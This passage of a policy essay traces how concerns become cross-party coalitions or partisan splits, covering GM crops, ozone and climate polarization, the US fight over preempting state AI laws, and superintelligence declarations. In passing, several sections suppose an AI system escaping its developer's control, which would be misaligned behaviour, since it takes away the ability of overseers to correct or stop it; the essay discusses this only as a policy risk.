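Critics reply that the campaign went far beyond consent, because a right to know justifies labels but not blocking crops that other people are willing to grow or eat. The evidence of harm was also weak. In the best-known case, a researcher claimed in 1998 that modified potatoes had damaged rats, but Britain's Royal Society judged the experiment flawed. Activists destroyed test crops, which helped to cut the number of European field trials from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Some of the lost trials could have provided the evidence on environmental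 safety that opponents said was missing. CORDIS's *Sceptical public leads biotech companies to turn their backs on EU* reports that the European Commission blamed "unjustified fears and prejudice" for driving companies away. Poor countries that exported food to Europe also hesitated to plant modified crops for fear of losing those customers.

It is easy to exaggerate what Europe lost by restricting modified crops. The National Academies found that Bt crops had reduced insecticide use and losses to insects, but that national crop yields in the United States had not risen noticeably faster since farmers adopted modified varieties. Critics of the restrictions are still right that the food is safe, and the campaigners against modified crops were right to demand labels. Clear labels and continued approvals would have met the demand for consent while giving up less of the crops' benefits, though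 supermarkets might still have refused to stock labeled products.

The Earth Day coalition was also broad, and much of what it said about pollution was true, so the breadth of a coalition is a poor guide to whether the danger is real. Farmers who disliked seed patents and churches that worried about poor countries made the campaign larger without providing evidence that modified soya was harmful to eat. The groups also hadn't reached their views independently. Leading activists had been sharing ideas and arguments across continents since the 1980s, so a mistake by one could easily spread to the rest.

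A broad coalition is better evidence of what people will accept than of how dangerous a technology is. If unions, churches and conservatives all object to superintelligence, politicians have a reason to ask whether its developers have the public's consent. But the chance that such a system would escape human control depends on how it works and what safeguards exist, not on how many groups object. Counting allies also settles little in the dispute over gene editing, because both sides have them. GMWatch reports that 300 organisations had backed a challenge by Slovakia, while ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) describes 30 farming and food organisations that welcomed the new law.

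## Ozone and climate change: one concern stayed shared, the other split by party

Scientists warned that both ozone depletion and climate change involved invisible gases altering the atmosphere, and that the damage would take decades to reverse. In March 1988 the US Senate approved a treaty to protect the ozone layer by 83 votes to 0. The parties drifted apart on climate change, and by 2010 Democrats were more than twice as likely as Republicans to think that global warming had already begun to have effects. Neither issue was clearly associated with one party at first, so comparing them helps explain how a shared concern becomes partisan, although two cases can't prove what made the difference.

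### Spray cans and skin cancer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and, most of all, aerosol sprays. They were popular because they weren't flammable or toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine speeds up the reactions that turn ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so one chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone blocks ultraviolet radiation, and by one 1971 estimate, losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

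The industry fought back much as oil companies later did over climate. An executive of DuPont, the largest producer, told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative". According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), the company asked Congress to wait two or three years for more research and warned that CFCs supported more than 200,000 American jobs. It also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat.

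Many American shoppers cut back on aerosol sprays without waiting for the research, and demand soon fell by more than half, according to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). In 1975 the household products maker Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other large companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and in 1978 the EPA banned all but essential uses of CFCs in sprays nationwide. Sunstein thinks people acted so readily because they could easily picture skin cancer and had little trouble doing without spray cans.

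Concern then faded, although the aerosol ban had not covered refrigerators, air conditioners or foam. In the early 1980s the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss from well over 10% to between 2 and 4%, and the new Reagan administration was wary of regulation. In 1982 members of the American delegation to international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

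### Why DuPont changed its position

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. Nobody had predicted this, and researchers disagreed at first about whether CFCs were to blame. But people could imagine a "hole" in the sky far more easily than a slow decline, and the discovery revived the issue before scientists had agreed on the cause.

The following summer, two DuPont scientists calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tried. In September 1986 the company announced its support for an international limit. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that it also had commercial reasons. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too many factories, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times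 as much, but customers would not pay that while CFCs were legal and cheap. Only governments could create a market for them, and a treaty would also bind DuPont's European competitors.

The structure of the industry made this easier. Fewer than half a dozen major companies dominated production, and each planned to specialise in different substitutes. The gas made up only a small part of the price of a refrigerator, which limited how much their customers stood to lose. DuPont also had a head start. According to Dialogue Earth, it patented a process for making the leading substitute in 1980, and in 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of "a billion-pound market".

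DuPont's change of position removed an obstacle, but the company did not lead the move to a ban. Greenpeace's hostile account, *Du Pont*, quotes the company as saying that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 24 March 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, ten days after the Senate approved the treaty and just after a scientific panel found ozone loss over the northern hemisphere too.

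Politicians had already gone further. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask Reagan to seek a cut of at least half. His budget officials were sceptical and the EPA was in favour. An analysis by his economic advisers helped settle the dispute. The table gives the EPA's estimates for the United States, as Sunstein reports them, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | Treaty | United States acts alone |
|---|---|---|
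| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Benefit per dollar spent | about $170 | about $65 |

The estimated benefits depend on forecasts of skin cancer up to 2165 and on the value economists put on a life, so they are very uncertain. But even if the estimates were ten times too high, the treaty would still have been well worth its cost. The United States also stood to gain even if no other country joined, which supporters of a nuclear freeze had never been able to say of their proposal.

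Governments agreed on the treaty, the Montreal Protocol, in September 1987. It required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century and gave developing countries longer. The Senate approved it "after only two minutes of debate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone*. Reagan called it "an important milestone" in a statement (Reagan Library, 1988), so Republican voters heard a conservative president endorse an environmental treaty. By the mid-2000s global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%.

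The evidence that ozone remained a shared concern comes from votes in Congress and shoppers' choices, not from polls that compare the parties. Some conservatives objected to the treaty. *Doomsday Déjà vu*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, called it a "cautionary tale" more than ten years later, but by then producers had moved away from CFCs. In 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to extend the treaty to HFCs, a group of CFC substitutes that strongly warm the climate, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *US ratifies global phase-out of HFCs*. Democrats and their allies held 50 seats, so at least 19 Republicans must have voted for it. The vote was far from unanimous, but it was remarkable for a measure against global warming.

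### How Democrats and Republicans parted on climate

In the early 1990s, the parties were not yet clearly divided on climate. Under George Bush, a Republican president, the United States was the first industrialised country to ratify the UN's 1992 climate convention, though his administration had insisted on leaving out binding limits. In 1997 senators from both parties voted 95 to 0 against joining a treaty that limited emissions from rich countries but not from China or India, the kind that governments agreed at Kyoto later that year.

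The gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worried "a great deal" about climate change grew from 14 percentage points in 2000 to 49 in 2017. The political scientists Merkley and Stecula cite these Gallup figures in an essay for the Breakthrough Institute.

McCright and Dunlap (2011) give the most detailed account of the early part of that period, in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*. They analysed ten national Gallup polls, one a year from 2001 to 2010. The table shows the share of each party's supporters who thought the effects of global warming had already begun, with gaps calculated before rounding.

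| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| 2003 | 60% | 42% | 18 |
| 2005 | 64% | 41% | 22 |
| 2007 | 70% | 46% | 24 |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 33 |
| 2009 | 68% | 32% | 36 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 |

Until 2008 the gap grew mainly because belief rose by 15 points among Democrats, while it fell by 7 among Republicans. Belief then fell in both parties, by 13 points among Republicans and 6 among Democrats. Each poll included roughly 400 supporters of each party, so a change of less than about 7 points from one year to the next could be chance, but the Republican fall of 11 points between 2008 and 2009 was probably real. The climate gap in 2005 was as wide as the 22-point gap that AP-NORC found in September 2026 on whether AI is developing too fast, but the questions are too different to forecast opinion on AI from the climate trend.

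Party might only have been standing in for something else, such as ideology, age or religion. McCright and Dunlap therefore used a statistical model that held these and several other traits constant. Its results imply that one step along their party scale towards the Democrats changed the logarithm of the odds of thinking that warming had begun by about

0.214 + 0.037 × (year − 2005.5),

where the odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. One step therefore raised the odds by about 5% in 2001 and 46% in 2010. Among people with the same ideology, party had hardly mattered at the start of the decade, and it mattered a great deal by the end.

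The partisan split over global warming must have widened mostly because people changed their minds, rather than because moderates who believed in it left the Republican Party. The share of Americans who called themselves Republicans did fall after 2003, but those who remained had changed little in average age, income and ideology. The split also widened fastest in 2009 and 2010, when Republicans were becoming slightly more liberal.

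The gap between the parties was wider among graduates. Among Democrats, 79% of graduates and 59% of non-graduates thought the effects of global warming had begun. Among Republicans, the figures were 45% and 40%. Only 37% of Republicans who said they understood global warming very well thought so, compared with 44% of other Republicans. People who are already sure of their opinion may be quicker to say they understand a subject, but that can't explain the wider gap among graduates. A more likely reason is that educated people follow politics more closely and know better what their side thinks.

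*The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) reported that the gap kept widening after 2010. Guber's *A Cooling Climate for Change* (2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found similar partisan divides on a range of environmental problems. Factors specific to climate, such as the cost of giving up coal, can therefore be only part of the cause.

### Which explanations fit the timing

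The cost of the remedy is the simplest explanation. Replacing CFCs affected a few chemical companies, while cutting carbon emissions affects almost everyone who drives or heats a home. Sunstein argues that the United States accepted the ozone treaty because officials thought it would cost the country little, and rejected the Kyoto treaty because they thought it would be expensive. Britain's behaviour supports this argument. It resisted controls on CFCs when a large British company exported them, and later supported controls on greenhouse gases. In a reply to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw objects that the two problems differ in other important ways and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable.

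Cost explains the treaties better than it explains the split between the parties. The 95 to 0 vote suggests that cost worried both parties. Cost also doesn't explain why voters would disagree about whether the planet is warming, rather than just about what to do. But high costs did give companies a reason to fight and politicians a dispute to take sides in.

Organised opposition to climate science began early enough to have helped cause the split. McCright and Dunlap say that fossil fuel companies, conservative foundations and think tanks began a coordinated campaign against the science in the early 1990s, about ten years before the party gap in their polls started to widen. *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation* (2025) still treats such well-funded campaigns as an important influence on opinion. But the CFC industry also paid for a campaign to raise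 doubts in the 1970s, and that didn't split the parties. Many fossil fuel companies, though not ExxonMobil, stopped attacking climate science after 1997, yet the gap grew most after that.

One reason for the difference may be that DuPont had another product to sell and ended its campaign when its interests changed, while conservative think tanks opposed climate policy on principle and kept campaigning. McCright and Dunlap's polls did not record who had seen the campaign's material, so they can't show how many people it persuaded.

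Cues from party leaders fit the timing better. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, their leaders attacked climate science, and in the 2000 presidential campaign Al Gore called for urgent action while George W. Bush questioned the evidence. In a 2007 survey of members of Congress, 95% of Democrats but only 13% of Republicans thought it proven that humans were warming the Earth. Only 72 members answered, but an 82-point gap is too large to dismiss. Among voters that year, the gap on a similar question was 24 points. Guber's *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2017) explains that voters use such cues as a shortcut on subjects they can't easily judge for themselves.

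American conservatives tend to doubt both evolution and global warming. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news more were more sceptical about climate, but no more sceptical about evolution, which politicians seldom discuss. If both doubts came from a general suspicion of science, following the news should have been related to each in the same way. Tesler also found that conservatives' views on climate varied with what leaders were saying, over time, between countries and in an experiment.

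However, voters do not simply copy their own party's leaders. In 2008 the Republican candidate for president, John McCain, supported limits on emissions, and Dunlap wondered in *Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows* whether this would influence Republican voters. They did not follow him, and in the next year's poll belief among them had fallen by 11 points. This is not a clean test, because McCain lost the election and was competing with many conservative commentators who said the opposite.

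Republicans may have turned against climate science partly because they kept hearing Democrats champion it. Merkley and Stecula (2020) reach this conclusion in *Party Cues in the News*. They combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986, and used software to measure the content of news coverage, including messages from each party's politicians. Scepticism, including among Republicans, rose and fell with these party cues, especially those from Democrats. To test whether the cues could cause the change, they also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

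The experiment makes their argument more credible, though it used an opt-in sample and couldn't reproduce years of news. The historical link could still have another cause. Democrats talk most about climate when they are trying to pass a law, and Republicans may be reacting to the law. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that leaders also respond to events. Critics think Merkley and Stecula underestimate organised denial. One reply in the Breakthrough Institute's *Who's to Blame for Climate Denialism?* points out that a confident performer with a good story is more persuasive than a nervous scientist full of caveats.

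In McCright and Dunlap's polls, Republican belief was no lower in 2007 than in 2006, the year Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out. The big fall came after the 2008 election, when Democrats controlled both the White House and Congress. Any backlash therefore seems to have been more against a Democratic government that could pass climate laws than against a Democratic spokesman. The recession may have contributed by making everyone less willing to worry about the climate. That would explain why belief fell among Democrats too, but not why it fell twice as far among Republicans.

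Distrust of regulation is older than the party split on climate change, so it can't explain the timing by itself. Reagan distrusted regulation and still signed the ozone treaty. But that distrust may explain which voters moved first. In 2001 liberals and conservatives were already 18 points apart on whether the effects of warming had begun, while Democrats and Republicans were only 11 points apart. By 2010 the party gap was nearly as wide as the ideological one, at 41 points compared with 44.

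The timing therefore best supports explaining the partisan split by leaders' cues and the issue's association with one party. Conservative distrust of regulation and the high cost of the remedy made those cues more persuasive. Organised opposition probably helped shape what Republican leaders said, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

### Signs that a concern is becoming partisan

The climate case suggests several signs to watch for on any issue. They come mostly from one country and one dispute, so a single sign could be a false alarm.

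- Politicians from different parties disagree about the danger much more than their voters do.
- The gap between the parties is wider among graduates and people who follow the news than among everyone else.
- Pollsters repeat a question in the same words, and the gap grows over several polls by more than chance can explain.
- One party's supporters change their minds after an election or a leader's speech, although nothing new has emerged about the danger.
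- Most of the politicians whom journalists quote in favour of action belong to the same party.
- People who used to argue about the remedy start to argue about whether the harm is real.
- Candidates need to take a particular side to win their party's nomination, as happened to many Republicans on climate in 2010.

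## The fight over a federal ban on state AI laws

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. Of all votes on AI, this one is the clearest evidence that people with opposing politics can win together. Attempts to revive the ban in Congress have failed, but by December 2026 it had not passed a national law on advanced AI either.

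### What the ban would have stopped

The ban was a form of preemption, in which the federal government overrides or blocks state laws. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a whole subject. In 2016, Congress preempted Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food.

The ban would have blocked laws such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required companies to take reasonable care to keep AI from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans or housing. The House's version would have stopped Colorado from enforcing the Act for ten years, and Congress offered no federal rule in its place.

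Few of the laws at stake dealt with advanced AI risk. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reports that the consumer group Public Citizen found at least 200 laws on automation that the ban would have blocked, including bans on deepfakes and rules for self-driving vehicles. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* puts the number of state AI laws at nearly 100, presumably because it uses a narrower definition. State legislatures were considering more than 1,000 other bills.

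### How the ban lost its support

The House passed the budget bill, including the ban, by 215 votes to 214 in May 2025. A no vote from Marjorie Taylor Greene, a populist Republican from Georgia, would have defeated the bill, and she later said she would have voted no if she had known about the ban.

Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass by a simple majority but excludes measures that aren't mainly about money. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on funding. States that enforced their own AI rules would lose access to $500 million in new federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. This solved the procedural problem but made the ban less popular. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws and disliked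 putting popular internet grants at risk.

Outside Congress, the opponents had little in common except that they wanted states to keep their powers. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wanted to keep protecting consumers. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, objected to Washington overriding their legislatures. Child safety groups such as Common Sense Media wanted states to be able to regulate chatbots and deepfakes, and the Teamsters union wanted them to be able to restrict driverless trucks. Musicians wanted to protect laws like Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy a performer's voice without permission. Populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon distrusted the technology companies that would benefit. AI safety groups also belonged to the alliance, which would have been large without them.

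Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had ties to several of these groups. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) quotes a statement in which she said she had long worked with state legislators and with parents who wanted to protect their children. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise, which Andrews describes in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* as a five-year pause with exceptions for laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses.

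The exceptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics expected companies to use that phrase against the laws Blackburn wanted to save. Her allies objected, and by Monday evening she had abandoned the deal. She joined the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to remove the ban completely. Blackburn said that the compromise could still let technology companies exploit children and artists, and that Congress should pass its own protections before blocking state ones.

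### Why 99–1 overstates the agreement

Cruz voted to remove his own proposal. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* (Brodkin, 2025) reports that he had accepted defeat by then. Other senators who liked the ban had no reason to support it on record after it had lost. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote against the amendment.

The real contest was probably much closer. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the ban, four Republicans were enough to remove it. Later the same day the Senate passed the rest of the budget 51 to 50, with the vice-president breaking the tie. If Blackburn had stuck to the compromise, a weaker ban might well have become law.

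The vote settled only who could regulate AI for now. A senator could vote to remove the ban because they supported strict rules, believed in states' rights or worried about broadband money. Some wanted federal rules instead. Cantwell said the result would allow senators to work together on a national framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

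People worried about advanced AI gained a lot from the ban's defeat, even though the alliance that preserved the states' power to regulate had formed mostly around other harms. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 followed. A ban would have prevented those states from enforcing such laws, or made enforcement expensive.

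### The case for one set of rules

Supporters of preemption argue that fifty sets of rules burden small firms most, because a start-up can't afford lawyers in every state. They also say that slowing American companies down would help China. Trump's December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), makes both arguments and adds that states sometimes regulate businesses beyond their borders. The Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, also supported a ban. According to S&P Global (2025), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035.

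That estimate comes from a group whose members would benefit, but the point about borders is serious. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so a strict law in California can affect customers in Texas, who had no vote on it. Contradictory state laws could also make it impossible to sell a product nationwide.

The argument about small firms is weaker for laws on catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 puts its main duties on a handful of very large developers, which already employ many lawyers. The need for a single standard also doesn't explain why Congress should remove state rules before writing any of its own. Many lawmakers made this objection in late 2025, fearing that a ban without a national framework would let deepfakes and AI-assisted scams spread unchecked, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*.

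### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025 House Republican leaders, at Trump's request, tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called it a "poison pill". The Congressional Progressive Caucus, the organised left of the House Democrats, voted to oppose any such provision, citing teenage suicides, deepfakes and faulty facial recognition (Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025)). Some Republicans disliked the idea too (Everett (2025), *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress*). On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it.

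Trump signed his executive order nine days later. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order used indirect pressure:

- The Justice Department had to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose some of their remaining broadband money.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.
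- White House advisers had to draft a federal law that would preempt state laws.

The order singled out Colorado's Act, which it said might force models to give false answers in order to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws.

The pressure worked in some places. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that Virginia's lawmakers held back on AI bills because of the threat to broadband funding, although the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for the list. Elsewhere, members of both parties kept introducing bills. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the Act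 with a law based mainly on giving people notice. Butler's group complained that many of the safety and testing requirements were gone. Colorado may have had other reasons to rewrite the Act, but the administration got much of what it wanted there without proving its legal theory.

### What Congress offered in return

Preemption became easier to defend once its supporters offered federal rules in exchange. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading companies twice a year. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support a bill.

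Unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, and House Democrats objected within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Some AI safety advocates also opposed it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Roll Call (2026) that preemption would be a "generational mistake". His group had already run advertisements in Trahan's home state.

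The two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would require the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in these areas, but they could still protect children and regulate companies that use AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached a vote of the full House.

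On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

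*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. Both would override California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. But Anthropic's draft set no standards for the outside evaluators, who could certify themselves, and it did not let the Commerce Department write any later. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that a court deciding whether to block a model would have to weigh the harm of blocking it but not the harm of leaving it available. He thought the draft would probably make court orders against dangerous models harder to get.

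An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft reflected policies the company had advocated openly since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI systems that escape containment. There is also a reasonable argument for involving a court. Months earlier, the Institute for Law & AI had complained about the use, without due process for the company affected, of legally doubtful powers that were never designed for advanced AI. But requiring an imminent risk suits a known cyberattack better than loss of control, where the government might have no proof until the model had escaped. Within days, Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it (Stanciuc,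 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

The table shows how the proposals changed.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | Child safety laws | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Almost all laws that regulate AI, for ten years | Blocked | Senate removed the ban |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Most AI laws, for five years | Exempt, with conditions | Blackburn withdrew |
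| Federal law planned in the executive order, December 2025 | Those that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy | Exempt | Congress has not passed one |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Exempt | Sponsors are considering changes |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Those on public disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, and state orders to suspend a model | Exempt | Anthropic is revising it |

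Each concession gave part of the 2025 alliance less reason to fight. The original ban threatened musicians, parents and truck drivers, while the latest bills mainly threaten state laws on catastrophic risk. AI safety groups will have fewer allies in defending those laws, unless the others join out of loyalty or a general distrust of preemption.

### A voluntary accord, and a new Congress

While Congress debated, the White House negotiated directly with AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Vice-President J.D. Vance said the administration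 preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. A voluntary agreement can't override state laws, so SB 53 still applies to companies that signed the accord.

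The November midterms gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). Two weeks after the election, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and states could be stricter. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that someone would have to decide which state laws count as more protective. A floor would answer Carson's main objection but give up the uniform rules that made companies and many Republicans want a federal law.

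### Why blocking is easier than lawmaking

To block a proposal, a coalition's members need to agree only that the proposal is worse than the status quo. In July 2025, they could vote against the federal ban and leave each state's AI laws in place without agreeing on a national model. Tennessee kept its protection for singers, and Colorado kept its rules on discrimination.

A coalition that wants to pass a law must agree on one text, including which companies it covers, who audits them, who can stop a model, who can sue and what happens to state laws. If 80% of the allies would accept the answer to each of these five questions, and their views on each were independent, only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, would accept the whole bill. Real views overlap more than that, and allies can trade concessions, but each new clause could still drive some of them away. The nuclear freeze campaign similarly lost supporters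 in Congress when it moved from a general resolution to cutting funds for particular weapons.

The rules of Congress also make it harder to pass a law than to block one. The ban's opponents needed only one majority vote in one chamber. To pass a law, they would need a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. They would also need the signature of a president who opposes strict regulation, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto.

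The alliance of 2025 has never united behind a bill. By March 2026 Blackburn was promoting her own national framework, and Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* shows how far her party had moved towards federal control. Many Democrats also want a national standard, but one that leaves states more power. Trahan's work with Obernolte comes closest to a cross-party law on advanced AI, and it set her against unions and safety groups that had been on the same side as most Democrats in 2025. Since then the allies have agreed more easily on statements of principle than on legislation, and super PACs have spent money on both sides of the preemption dispute.

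Congress can legislate on AI when the harm is narrow and the remedy is obvious. In May 2025, while the House was preparing to pass the ban, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The House had passed it 409 to 2, and Ted Cruz was its lead sponsor in the Senate.

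## Joint declarations by left, right, labour and faith groups

The Future of Life Institute has persuaded both Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, formerly Barack Obama's national security adviser, to sign two documents about AI. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 makes a single demand. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 lists 33 principles on subjects ranging from children to corporate liability. Campaigners who want to stop superintelligence disagree about which document is the better model for a broad coalition.

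### A prohibition with two conditions

The Statement came out on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. They did not say who would impose the prohibition, who would decide whether scientists broadly agreed, or how much public support would be enough.

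*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories who seldom appear together. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* page shows more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

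The text was short enough to be read in different ways. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a demand for adequate safety measures. Whether it is read as a ban or as a safety requirement, a company that couldn't show its system was safe would have to stop, but Russell's reading sounds much less drastic.

The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, overstated public support. He said "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently because only 5% of people in the institute's poll supported unregulated development. In the same poll, 64% took the Statement's position that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

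### Ninety people in a New Orleans hotel

The Pro-Human AI Declaration came out of a private conference in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that about 90 people, including church leaders, conservative academics and union officials, arrived without knowing who else was coming. The conference website for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists participants from the Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. None of these three organisations endorsed the final text, though this may only be because their staff lacked the authority to sign.

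The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. In 2017 it had held a conference at Asilomar, California, that produced 23 principles, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that corporate interests come to dominate such meetings because of the companies' size and money. Leaving companies out probably made it easier to agree. It also meant nobody had to explain how a company would comply with the principles, or at what cost.

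Even the least popular principle won the approval of 94% of those present, so only about five people in 90 withheld it. The share who liked the whole text could be much lower, since five objections to each of the 33 principles would make 165, enough for everyone there to dislike at least one. One version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* asks signatories only to "agree with the spirit" of the principles. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the declaration but noted that some provisions on liability and competition would "need elaboration".

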